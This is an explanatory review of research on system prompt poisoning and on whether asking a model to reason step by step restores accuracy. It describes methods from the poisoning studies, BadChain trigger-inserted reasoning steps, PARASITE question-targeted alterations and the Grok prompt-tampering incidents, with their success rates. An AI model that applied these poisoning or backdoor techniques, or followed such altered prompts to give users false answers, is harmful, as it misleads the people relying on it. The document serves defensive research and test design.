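# Robustness of chain-of-thought prompting to altered system prompts

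## System prompts, step-by-step prompts and the threat

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with a language model. It sets out the model's task and rules, and may include a few solved examples. Chain-of-thought prompting, or step-by-step prompting, asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. People adopted it because it raised accuracy on problems that need several steps, such as arithmetic word problems.

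Someone may change a system prompt without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. A user who then gets odd answers usually cannot see or repair the altered text, but can still ask the model to reason step by step, hoping this leads it back to the right answer. There is little direct evidence on whether this works, and most of it comes from two versions of one study, *System Prompt Poisoning* (Li, Guo and Cai, 2025). Li, Guo and Cai altered the system prompts of several commercial models and, in one experiment, added step-by-step requests on the user's side.

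### How a conversation reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, although the chat window shows separate messages. According to OpenAI's formatting guide for its gpt-oss models, software wraps each message in special markers that show where it begins and ends and which role it comes from. The text begins with a system message, which gives the model's identity, the current date and a setting for how much the model should reason. A developer message follows, with instructions for the application and a list of tools, which are programs the model can call (such as a weather lookup). The user's question comes next, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The software converts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model continues it. If the model calls a tool, the software appends the tool's output as another message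 and runs the model again. When the user asks a second question, the application sends the earlier messages with it, so every request begins with the system and developer messages.

In OpenAI's scheme, "system" messages come from OpenAI, and the text that most people call the system prompt is the developer message, according to the same guide. In ordinary usage and in the research on poisoning, "system prompt" covers standing instructions and examples, whether they come from OpenAI or the developer.

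Each role also has a rank. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) puts root rules at the top, which no message can override. System messages come next, followed by developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which are defaults that even the context of a conversation can override. Tool outputs, quoted passages and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority of their own. An older version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, ranked platform first, then developer, then user. The newer version replaces "platform" with root and system.

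An example in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) shows how a developer's message outranks a user's. The developer's message tells the model to act as a maths tutor and help without giving the answer away. The user begs for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should follow the developer's message and offer a hint about factoring. The ranking doesn't depend on who wrote the developer's message, so if an intruder had rewritten it, the intruder's text would hold the same rank.

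Under the Model Spec, a model should apply the ranking by gathering every instruction in the conversation, then dropping those that conflict with a higher-ranked one, those that a later message at the same level replaces, and those that look like mistakes. A request to think step by step easily survives because it conflicts with almost no other instruction. If an altered developer message tells the model to give false answers and the user asks for steps, a model that follows the published order could satisfy both by writing steps that end in a false answer. However, if the alteration is blatant, the model might drop it as an apparent mistake. How faithfully models follow the order in practice is an empirical question. The order is also OpenAI's own, so it applies only by analogy to Gemini-2.5-flash, the Google model on which Li and colleagues tried the step-by-step request.

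### What "think step by step" still adds

Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens and sells 19 pens. How many are left? A plain prompt contains only this question, and the model may give a number without showing any steps. A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" but no examples. The model then tends to write that 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 19 = 29, so 29 pens are left. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt puts one or more solved problems before the question. One might be about a cook who has 3 trays of 8 eggs and breaks 5, with the solution that 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19, so 19 eggs are left. The model then uses the same steps to solve the pen problem.

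*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) introduced prompts with worked examples, and *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that the bare instruction could have much of the same effect. The usual explanation is that a language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written "48", that number is part of the input for the subtraction, and the model no longer has to reach 29 in one step. The system prompt is also part of the preceding text, so it affects each step as well as the answer.

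Since then, developers have trained models to write out reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. These are called reasoning models. In an example from OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss, a user asks for 2 + 2, and the model first writes a note that this is simple arithmetic, then answers 4. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company once had a rule advising models to show their work before answering hard problems that require calculation, but current models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes.

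Step-by-step prompts now help less than they did. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested them on models with and without built-in reasoning. Models without it improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable. The gain was mainly in models that do not work in steps by default. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer. These measurements date from June 2025, and the models have changed since. OpenAI's remark of March 2026 is consistent with these results, but it describes the company's training and includes no measurements.

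A test of the phrase as a remedy therefore measures different things on the two kinds of model. On a model without built-in reasoning, adding the phrase can switch the steps on, so the test compares reasoning with no reasoning. A reasoning model produces the steps in both conditions, and the phrase adds at most a little more reasoning. If accuracy has already collapsed under an altered prompt while the model was reasoning by default, asking it to reason can do little to help. The phrase also has a weak effect compared with the setting for reasoning effort, which in the gpt-oss format is in the system message, where an ordinary user can't change it.

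### How a system prompt comes to be altered

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can freely rewrite the system prompt but cannot change the users' messages. This attacker knows roughly what the application is for, but not what people will ask it or which company supplies the model. The model itself stays intact, so any harm comes only through the altered system prompt.

The paper lists several ways to get that access, none of which requires the victim to do anything unusual. An intruder can exploit a flaw in the application's software, and the paper cites one catalogued vulnerability, CVE-2024-27564, as a possible way in. An intruder can also exploit a flaw in a third-party library, a package of ready-made code. Many developers build on frameworks such as LangChain, and if a framework relied on an outside library to store conversation history, a flaw in that library could expose the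 system prompt of every application built on the framework. Someone who intercepts the traffic between the developer's server and the model can also change the prompt in transit.

Attackers can also distribute their own product. They write a harmful system prompt, build it into an attractive assistant and offer the assistant in an app store or on a model-sharing site. Users who install it never had a clean version. To target developers, attackers can use a library with a hidden back door. A pre-packaged assistant complicates testing because there may be no original system prompt to compare against.

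Li and colleagues argue that these routes are plausible, and each has precedents in ordinary software security, but they did not demonstrate any of them. In their experiments, they prepared the altered prompts themselves and sent them through the models' standard interfaces. They therefore measured what happens after a prompt is altered, but not how often such alterations occur.

Their list also leaves out people who already have access, and the best-known public case seems to involve one. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the bot that writes these replies, according to an xAI statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For some hours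 the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. When one user asked why, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported.

xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and reversed it. The company conceded that the change had got round its code review for prompts, and it promised checks to stop its own employees from modifying the prompt in this way, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. That promise is the main reason to read the case as an insider's work. xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had blamed an unauthorized change for an earlier incident, in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist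 responses* (2025).

This account comes from the company itself and includes no measurement of how well Grok answered ordinary questions that day. It does show that a small edit to a widely used product's system prompt can reach many conversations within hours, and that a formal review process may not stop it. The edit came to light because users who asked about baseball and read about South Africa could tell that something was wrong. An edit that made a calculation come out slightly too low would be much harder for them to notice.

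An alteration also need not be malicious. Someone authorised to edit the prompt can add a line with unforeseen effects, and the assistant's users will be as unaware of it as they would be of an attacker's edit. This may have happened in July 2025, when Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler" and xAI then removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that earlier changes to the prompt appeared to have encouraged the bot to reproduce toxic content. The motive for a change hardly matters to how the user's question is answered, so a remedy, if there is one, has to counteract the altered text whatever the reason for it.

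### Prompt injection and the question to test

Prompt injection is probably the best-known attack on language models. The attacker places instructions in text with low authority, such as a user's message, or a web page or document that the model reads through a tool. For example, a calendar entry might contain an instruction to ignore the assigned task and do something else. Because the system prompt is sound and the hostile text has less authority or none, a model that strictly follows the order of precedence will ignore the hostile text. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to follow that order more reliably.

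When an attacker alters the system prompt, this defence works in the attacker's favour, because the hostile text now outranks the user's honest request. Training a model to follow its system prompt more strictly helps against injection, but it may well make the altered text harder for a user to override.

Li and colleagues put the contrast in symbols. Write f(s, x) for the model's output when the system prompt is s and the user's prompt is x. In prompt injection the attacker leaves s alone and finds a substitute x′ such that

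f(s, x′) ≠ f(s, x).

In system prompt poisoning the attacker leaves the users' prompts alone and finds a substitute s′ such that

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in a set X of user prompts.

The phrase "for every x" expresses their main point about scope, which is that an altered system prompt affects every later conversation, while an injected message spoils one output. The distinction is a little too sharp, since a hostile web page can also affect every assistant that reads it. But the page has no effect until it is opened, whereas the system prompt is present in every conversation.

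The second formula is too broad as a definition of harm. It requires only that the outputs differ, so a correct answer in different words would count as harm. Many models choose their words partly at random, so even the same system prompt and question can produce two different texts. The set X may also consist of only one prompt. A better test is to count correct answers to problems with known solutions, as Li and colleagues do in their experiments with mathematics and programming tasks.

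An experiment could test the user's hope by measuring one model's accuracy on the same set of problems under the original system prompt, under the altered one, and under the altered one with a step-by-step request in each user message. The hope would be refuted if the request did not return accuracy to its level under the original system prompt.

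## Choosing the alteration to test

To test whether a step-by-step request restores correct answers, a tester first needs an alteration that makes answers wrong. Alterations differ in which answers they affect and what kind of errors they cause, so a poorly matched set of questions can hide the damage completely. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as damage, then choose the alteration and the questions together.

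### Defining harm as lost accuracy

Li and colleagues define poisoning with a formula that requires only that the output change for every user prompt in a set X. Harmless rewording, random variation and improvements can therefore all satisfy it. In an appendix, they report alterations that raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and these also fit the formula.

The formula is also too strict in one respect. Suppose an alteration turns 40 correct answers into wrong ones on a set of 100 yes-or-no questions with one-word answers. The damage is severe, but the formula does not hold for the whole set because the other 60 outputs stay the same. It does hold for the 40 affected questions alone, but testers can identify those only after the run, and almost any edit will pass if they may choose X at that point.

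A definition based on accuracy avoids these problems. The tester fixes a set D of n problems with known answers in advance. Let p(s, x) be the probability that the model's final answer to problem x is correct under system prompt s. The accuracy under s is the average of these probabilities,

A(s) = (1/n) Σ p(s, x), summed over all x in D,

and an altered prompt sₚ is harmful on D, by a margin m over the original prompt sₜ, when

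A(sₜ) − A(sₚ) ≥ m.

Different wording no longer matters, and neither does random variation if m is larger than the gap expected between two runs under the same prompt. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 90%, the standard deviation is about 2 points for the score of a single run and about 3 for the difference between two runs. A fall of 3 points between single runs would therefore be very weak evidence of an effect, but a fall of 30 would be hard to explain by chance.

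This definition leaves out the editor's intent, which seems right, because a well-meant edit can also do harm. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) studied altered system prompts that mislead a model only on chosen questions. As a possible defence, Pham and Le had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correct the grammar and spelling of these prompts without changing the meaning. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then answered in its own words, its score on questions that the alteration did not target fell from 41.6 to 21.7 out of 100. The prompts were already altered, so the result doesn't show how proofreading affects a sound prompt, but it suggests that edits meant to preserve the meaning can still hurt performance. A tester can check for this by also running a reworded copy of the original prompt. If accuracy falls just as far with the copy, the content of the alteration is probably not the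 cause.

### Contrary instructions

The simplest alteration is a contrary instruction, which tells the model to do the opposite of its task. For example, if an assistant sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, an intruder might tell it to swap the two labels. Li and colleagues call this kind of alteration "brute-force" poisoning.

On a task with two possible answers, this leaves a recognisable error, because accuracy can fall well below the 50% that guessing would give. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time under the original prompt and, after the alteration, reverses a fraction q of its answers. Its accuracy becomes

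0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q,

which is 23% when q = 0.8. A merely confused model would drift towards 50%. A score of 23% means that the model still tells positive from negative reviews quite well and then usually reports the wrong label.

Arithmetic has no such natural opposite. A model told to give a false answer to the pen problem might replace the correct answer, 29, with 28, 31 or 290, and its errors need not share any pattern. The tester would see accuracy collapse but would find it harder than in a two-way task to tell a model that obeys the instruction from one that can no longer do the sum.

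A contrary instruction is also obvious enough that a developer who glances at the prompt will probably notice it, and the model might dismiss it as a mistake. It tests obedience more than reasoning, because the model can work through a review correctly, conclude that it is positive and then write "negative" because the system prompt requires it. Asking for more reasoning steps would not change that final answer.

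### Examples with false answers or false steps

Many system prompts contain a few solved examples, which someone can alter without adding a suspicious instruction. Wrong-answer examples pair ordinary questions with false answers, and the model has to infer from the pairs what to do. Li and colleagues call this "adaptive in-context" poisoning. If the false answers follow a rule, such as always naming the smaller of two numbers as the larger, a model that picks up the rule will repeat it. Arbitrary false answers give the model no rule to learn, so they would probably cause scattered errors or have little effect.

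Flawed-reasoning examples contain steps with a fallacy, so the model has a procedure to copy. Li and colleagues call this "adaptive CoT" (chain of thought) and illustrate it with a false rule for comparing decimals, which treats the digits after the point as whole numbers. Someone using this rule to find the larger of 9.7 and 9.8 compares 7 with 8 and correctly chooses 9.8. Given 7.8 and 7.18, the same person compares 8 with 18 and wrongly chooses 7.18, when 7.8 is larger because it equals 7.80.

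The table shows the answer to "Which is larger?" under the correct rule, the flawed rule and an instruction to give the opposite of the correct answer.

| Pair | Correct rule | Flawed rule | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 and 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 7.1 and 7.18 | 7.18 | 7.18 | 7.1 |
| 7.8 and 7.18 | 7.8 | 7.18 | 7.18 |

Only the pair 7.8 and 7.18 can show whether a model has adopted the flawed rule, since both rules give the same answer for the other two. The rules always give the same answer when the numbers have the same whole part and the same number of decimal places. A test made up only of such pairs would show no loss of accuracy even if the model used the flawed rule every time.

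Mixing different lengths helps only partly, because the flawed rule still gives the right answer for many such pairs. For any given whole part, there are 810 pairs in which one number has a single decimal from .1 to .9 and the other has two decimals from .10 to .99. In 9 of them the numbers are equal, like 7.8 and 7.80. Under the flawed rule, the number with two decimals is always larger, because every whole number from 10 to 99 exceeds every one from 1 to 9. This is wrong for 360 of the other 801 pairs, or 45%, so a model that had fully adopted the rule would still score 55% on them. If half the test consisted of pairs with equally many decimals, the model would score about 78%, and a tester might conclude that the alteration had only partly worked. The same model would score zero on a test limited to pairs where the flawed and correct rules disagree.

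The other pairs are still useful as a control. A model given a contrary instruction would choose 7.18 over 7.8, but it would also choose 9.7 over 9.8. A model that chooses 7.18 over 7.8 but correctly chooses 9.8 over 9.7 is more likely to be using the flawed rule. The tester also needs the model's answers to the same pairs under the original prompt, because some models may choose 7.18 over 7.8 without any alteration.

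In the automated version of Li and colleagues' attack, the flawed-reasoning examples also end in wrong answers, so a fall in accuracy could come from the false steps, the false answers or both. The name "adaptive CoT" suggests a cleaner comparison than the experiment allows. One could separate the two causes by using only examples in which the fallacy happens to give the right answer, such as comparing 9.7 and 9.8. If the model then failed to compare 7.8 and 7.18 correctly, but succeeded under the original prompt, the false steps would be the likely cause. Such examples would also be hard to detect, because a reviewer who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

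### Steps that a trigger inserts

Older evidence also suggests that the steps matter more than the answers. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) altered some of the worked examples in a step-by-step prompt by adding a trigger (a short string of symbols or a rare phrase) and an extra reasoning step just before the answer. On arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1. Without the trigger, the model should answer 29 to the pen problem. If the problem contained the trigger and the attack succeeded, the model would correctly work out 29, then add the false step and answer 60.9.

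Xiang and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, using six sets of problems in arithmetic, common sense and letter manipulation. The extra step moved multiple-choice answers one letter along, such as from C to D, and reversed true-or-false answers. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced both the extra step and the kind of answer that follows from it. The average success rate was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2.

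For comparison, they altered the answers in the examples without inserting the extra step. This succeeded in at most 18.3% of cases for any model and set of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4 gave the altered kind of answer only 4.8% of the time when the examples contained sound steps followed by a false answer, compared with at least 97% with the inserted step. The model apparently needed a step connecting the calculation to the false answer.

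Their results also show that the probability of the attacker's exact answer is a poor measure of how well an alteration works, because a model's own mistakes can make the alteration look weaker than it is. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 followed the symbol trigger in 82.4% of cases but gave exactly 2.1 times the right answer in only 47.1%. It had to solve the problem first to produce that number, and without any attack it solved 71.5% of them.

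On GSM8K, the attack depended heavily on the trigger's position. The examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When Xiang and colleagues moved it to the middle in new GSM8K questions, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.0% to 6.0%. Moving the trigger made almost no difference on true-or-false questions.

*BadChain* is now mainly of historical interest. It used models from 2023 and relied on worked examples, which developers need less with current reasoning models. Its attacker could also place a trigger in the user's question, whereas the attacker in the study by Li and colleagues controls only the system prompt. The paper is still relevant because its attack succeeded even though the models were reasoning step by step.

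### Alterations that act on chosen questions

An attacker who cannot change the user's question can use its subject as the trigger. Pham and Le tested this with *PARASITE*, earlier called CAIN. In their scenario, someone publishes a useful-looking system prompt, perhaps for a history tutor, on a prompt-sharing site. The tutor answers most questions normally but gives a false answer to one question the attacker has chosen, even when a user rephrases it. Pham and Le estimate that preparing such a prompt costs about $2 per targeted question.

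Average accuracy can conceal this kind of damage. If a test contains 1,000 questions and the alteration makes the model fail on 10 of them, accuracy falls by a single point. The definition therefore needs two sets of problems, the target questions T and the other questions B:

A(sₜ) − A(sₚ) ≥ m on T, and A(sₜ) − A(sₚ) ≤ e on B,

where e is the small loss that users would be unlikely to notice. In an experiment the tester knows T. A user who has installed the tutor does not, and could ask it hundreds of questions without finding the altered one.

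In their main experiment, Pham and Le used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each open model, they took 100 questions that, by their account, the model had answered correctly under an ordinary system prompt. They then altered the prompt to make the model answer one target question wrongly, and repeated this for each question. They tested each altered prompt on new wordings of its target question and on 1,000 unrelated questions. They report the number of new wordings per question as 100 in one place and 10 in another. For each of the two OpenAI models, they used only 10 target questions to save money.

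They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares scores under the ordinary and altered prompts.

| Model | Other questions, ordinary → altered | Target questions, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.1 → 63.8 | 54.0 → 33.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.0 → 66.8 | 96.5 → 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.3 → 45.2 | 99.8 → 27.5 |
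| DeepSeek-7B | 52.1 → 44.0 | 100.0 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 → 50.3 | 95.5 → 34.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 54.8 → 49.1 | 100.0 → 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 → 71.4 | 99.3 → 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.2 → 61.0 | 99.6 → 69.5 |

On five of the six open models, the target score fell by 60 to 72 points. Llama2-7B is odd because it scored only 54.0 on questions it had supposedly answered correctly before. GPT-4o-mini lost 47 points on the target questions and none on the others, which comes closest to a purely conditional alteration. On Llama2-13B and Llama 3.1, scores on the other questions fell by 18 and 19 points, which users might well notice. Pham and Le also report a loss of about 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but only compared with using no system prompt. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the loss was about 6 points.

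These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct reply can score low. One question asks for Christian Doppler's nationality, and the reference answer is "Austrian". The reply "Christian Doppler was Austrian" is correct, but only one of its four words matches, so its F1 is 40. An alteration that only made the model wordier would therefore lower the score. Some answers did become false. Under one altered prompt, DeepSeek-7B called Doppler a German physicist. But the fall in scores probably overstates the number of false answers, and a tester would do better to judge each answer as right or wrong.

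Pham and Le also tried to make models choose a particular false answer to TruthfulQA questions, which cover common misconceptions, health, politics and similar subjects. Here a higher score on the target questions means a more successful attack. They prepared the altered prompts on questions with two options and then tested them in other formats. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for the false answer was 73.0 with two options, 70.8 with four, and 62.2 when the model answered in its own words. They take this as evidence that the altered prompt changes the model's internal reasoning about the subject. However, the ordinary prompt already scored 41.5 with two options and 58.6 in free text. The evidence for a deeper change is therefore weak on this model, because the alteration added about 32 points with two options but less than 4 in free text.

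Conditional alterations may be the most worrying kind in practice, but we can learn little from these experiments about step-by-step prompting. The ordinary system prompt included an instruction to answer "without any explanations", and Pham and Le studied only single exchanges. If a user asked this model for steps, the request would conflict with the system prompt, and if the model refused to show them, we would not learn whether reasoning helps. A tester using such an alteration would have to remove that instruction from both versions of the prompt and measure the damage again, since an alteration prepared for short answers might work less well once the model writes out its reasoning. A prompt that gives the model a concealed aim, such as favouring one supplier, would need a different measure, because every fact in the model's answers could be correct.

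## Running the recovery test

Once the tester has chosen an alteration and a matching set of problems, the test takes four runs of one model on those problems:

1. the original system prompt with the plain questions
2. the altered system prompt with the plain questions
3. the original system prompt with a step-by-step request added to every question
4. the altered system prompt with the same request added

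The model version, its settings, the length limit and the scoring program stay the same in every run. The second run shows how much the alteration reduces accuracy, and the fourth shows how much of that loss the request recovers.

### Comparing the four scores

The third run matters even though the original prompt is known to work, because the request can raise accuracy on its own, especially in a model without built-in reasoning. Suppose such a model scores as follows.

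| System prompt | Plain questions | With step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 80% |
| Altered | 20% | 60% |

The request raised the score back to 60%, where it was before the alteration. With the unaltered system prompt, the same request would have given 80%, so the alteration still lowers the score by 20 points.

The recovered fraction is the share of the lost accuracy that a countermeasure wins back. If A(s) is the accuracy with plain questions under system prompt s, and A⁺(s) the accuracy with the request, then

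R = (A⁺(sₚ) − A(sₚ)) / (A(sₜ) − A(sₚ)),

where sₜ is the original prompt and sₚ the altered one. In the example R is 40/40, or 100%. The damage that remains, A⁺(sₜ) − A⁺(sₚ), is 20 points. A tester should report both numbers. On a reasoning model they will usually tell the same story, because the request barely changes accuracy under the original prompt.

The third run also exposes faults in the scoring. A request for steps makes replies longer, and a long reply may hit the length limit or cause the program that looks for the answer to misread it. Both kinds of fault occurred in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026), where chains of "agents" wrote Python programs. Each agent was a separate call to a model with its own role. Under an ordinary prompt, one small model spent thousands of characters on a project plan and never wrote any code. Another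 time, a reviewing agent correctly reported a bug, but the software accepted the faulty program because the report contained the phrase that signalled approval. Reading a sample of replies from each run would catch such errors.

All four runs use the same problems, so the tester can compare them problem by problem. The score can stay the same even if the request corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others. McAllister and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores problems with the same result in both runs and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the request corrected six answers and spoiled none, the probability of a split that uneven by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five corrected and none spoiled, it would be about 6%.

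A tester who tries several alterations and several countermeasures also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. McAllister and colleagues made this correction, and some of their smaller differences were then no longer significant. They also set the model to output the most probable token at every step, so that a repeated run would give the same text. If a commercial service doesn't allow that, the tester can run each condition several times to see how much the scores vary between runs.

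### A control for added examples

Alterations that add solved examples need a fifth run, using the original prompt plus the same number of correct examples. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether accuracy fell because the examples were false or simply because examples were added.

Worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models correct, detailed solutions to similar problems, written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics set, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the loss was 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. The models often treated the new problem as the example and copied steps that did not apply. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the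 size of those losses is uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both sets.

The same control applies when a user supplies correct examples as a remedy. If two good examples lower a reasoning model's accuracy even under a sound prompt, their effect under an altered prompt combines a benefit with that harm. However, the examples in this experiment were long reasoning traces, and two short ones might do less harm.

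### Choosing the model and the task

The test is most informative on a model whose built-in reasoning the tester can switch on and off. Both conditions then use the same model, so differences in size or training can't explain the result. Asking for reasoning adds little if a model always reasons, and results from a model without built-in reasoning may not apply to the products people now use.

The task should have answers that a program can check. The model should solve most of the problems under the original prompt, or there will be little accuracy to lose. The problems should also take several steps, since asking for steps can't help much with a question the model answers from memory. The MATH problems fit well because the answer is usually a number or an expression that a model will rarely guess correctly. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, is another common choice, and automatic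 tests check whether each program works.

The outcome can also depend on the number of altered examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added growing numbers of faulty examples to step-by-step prompts for open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested false answers and false steps separately, with one version that replaced the final answer but kept the correct steps, and another that kept the correct answer but altered the steps, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs.

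With four or five examples, accuracy was hardly different whether the examples were faulty or correct. With 40 faulty examples, it fell by about half on GSM8K and on a set of questions about dates, whichever part of the examples was false. On yes-or-no questions about whether a coin still shows heads after several flips, false answers lowered accuracy the most and false steps had little effect. The false answers in that task were always the reverse of the correct ones, so the models had a simple pattern to learn.

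A tester who tried only five examples on these models might therefore have called the alteration harmless and missed the serious loss that 40 examples would have shown. Yang and colleagues placed the examples in ordinary prompts and tested no reasoning models, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a system prompt on a current commercial model. Commercial models have more training in following instructions, and an altered system prompt can also contain an order to treat the examples as the model's standard, as one illustration in the first version of the poisoning study does. A tester should decide whether to include such an order, because the alteration then involves more than the examples.

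### Placement and conversation length

Researchers sometimes put the altered text in the user's message instead of the system field. The first version of the study distinguishes "explicit" system prompts, which go in the system field, from "implicit" ones, which sit at the top of the user's message and are separated from the question by a label such as "Question:". Many simple applications use implicit prompts. The placement may change the result of the recovery test, because altered text in the user's message has no higher rank than the request. A countermeasure that works there might therefore fail against the same text in the system field. The tester should use the same placement as the real application.

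The other choice is whether to run the problems in separate calls or in one long conversation. In separate calls, the model receives only the system prompt and the current problem, so one answer can't influence another. In a conversation, the model also receives its earlier answers. If the alteration made those answers wrong, they become further examples of wrong answers.

The first version illustrates how this could spread the damage. Suppose an assistant rates how positive a sentence is, from 0 to 1, and altered examples give "It is a sunny day" a score of only 0.2 and a sentence about Friday 0.1. An attacker who can send a few messages at the start of the conversation then writes one sentence about receiving chocolate because it was Friday and another about going for a picnic on a sunny day. The model gives both low scores. When a real user later writes about receiving chocolate at a picnic,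 the model may rate that sentence low too, although it mentions neither Friday nor the weather.

Conversations are closer to ordinary use than separate calls, but they complicate the statistics. McNemar's test and the usual margins of error assume that the problems are independent, and 500 turns of one conversation are not. It makes sense to run separate calls first, then several conversations with the problems in different orders.

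### The first version of the study

Guo and Cai released the first version of *System Prompt Poisoning* in May 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks: rating emotion, detecting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, comparing decimals and answering logic questions. For conversations, they put the previous five rounds before each new question and summarised any earlier ones.

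Guo and Cai rated each combination of alteration, model and task as highly effective, partly effective or not effective. Contrary instructions worked in every setting. Wrong-answer examples were most effective on decimal comparison, and had more effect in conversations than in separate calls. Flawed-reasoning examples were typically effective on the models they classed as non-reasoning, moderately effective on large reasoning models and not very effective on the smaller DeepSeek-R1.

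These ratings don't show whether "partly effective" means a loss of 10 points or 60, and they provide no baseline for calculating a recovered fraction. The paper reports no success rates, so any percentage a summary attributes to this version must come from elsewhere. Guo and Cai also classed GPT-4o as a reasoning model, although OpenAI did not train it to write a separate reasoning trace before answering. Without GPT-4o, their evidence on reasoning models comes only from the two sizes of DeepSeek-R1.

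The test of user-side prompting gave flawed-reasoning examples to DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classifies as having no built-in reasoning. It used two tasks on which this alteration worked especially well, comparing decimals and finding vulnerabilities. Simply asking the model to think step by step did not stop it from following the fallacy.

In the decimal task, the error went away only when the user's message set out the correct procedure in detail. For 7.8 and 7.18, the procedure might be to write both numbers with two decimals, compare the whole parts, and then compare 80 with 18. In the vulnerability task, the user's message included hints about the possible kinds of vulnerability, but the false logic in the system prompt still affected the model heavily.

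Guo and Cai concluded that step-by-step prompting can help if the user provides detailed, clear instructions that the model can easily follow. That reading of their result is generous, because the remedy that worked was to give the model the correct method, which the user had to know already. Someone who can explain how to compare two decimals has little need for a model to do it. For finding vulnerabilities, there may be no short procedure to supply, and people often ask a model to look for vulnerabilities because they can't list them themselves.

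The experiment also gave the bare request little chance to make a difference. The flawed examples already showed solutions in numbered steps, and their questions asked the model to analyse step by step, so DeepSeek-V3 was likely to write steps with or without the user's request. A contrary instruction, or examples that contained only false answers, would have tested the request more fairly, because the request might then have led the model to reason in steps when it otherwise would not have.

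Guo and Cai used another language model to generate the decimal questions, which they call "two-digit decimal" comparisons. It is therefore also unclear how many of the pairs could reveal the flawed rule.

The abstract claims that poisoning also weakens retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but the paper reports no experiment on retrieval.

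### The second version of the study

By October 2025, Li had joined Guo and Cai, and a second version replaced the ratings with accuracy scores. It used four models, 500 MATH problems and HumanEval, and an automated procedure now produced the altered prompts. The table gives the MATH scores of Gemini-2.5-flash, which has built-in reasoning, called thinking, that testers can switch off.

| System prompt | Thinking on | Thinking off |
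|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Contrary instruction | 0.8% | 25.2% |
| Wrong-answer examples | 2.4% | 39.4% |
| Flawed-reasoning examples | 1.8% | 41.0% |

With thinking on, the model solved 466 of the 500 problems under the original prompt but only 4 to 12 under the altered prompts. With thinking off, it still solved 126 to 205 under the altered prompts. Thinking added less than 4 percentage points under the original prompt, but under the altered prompts, scores were 24 to 39 points lower with thinking on than with it off. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large, since the margin of error on each score is at most about 4 points. The near-zero scores don't show whether the model reasoned badly or reasoned well and then gave a false answer.

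With thinking off, the model scored 89.6% on multi-step problems, which suggests that it still worked through most of them in its visible reply, as chat models commonly do in mathematics. The comparison is therefore probably between a model that reasons in its reply and one that also writes a reasoning trace first. The comparison still counts against the user's hope, because the additional reasoning did not protect the model on this task and may have made the alteration more effective.

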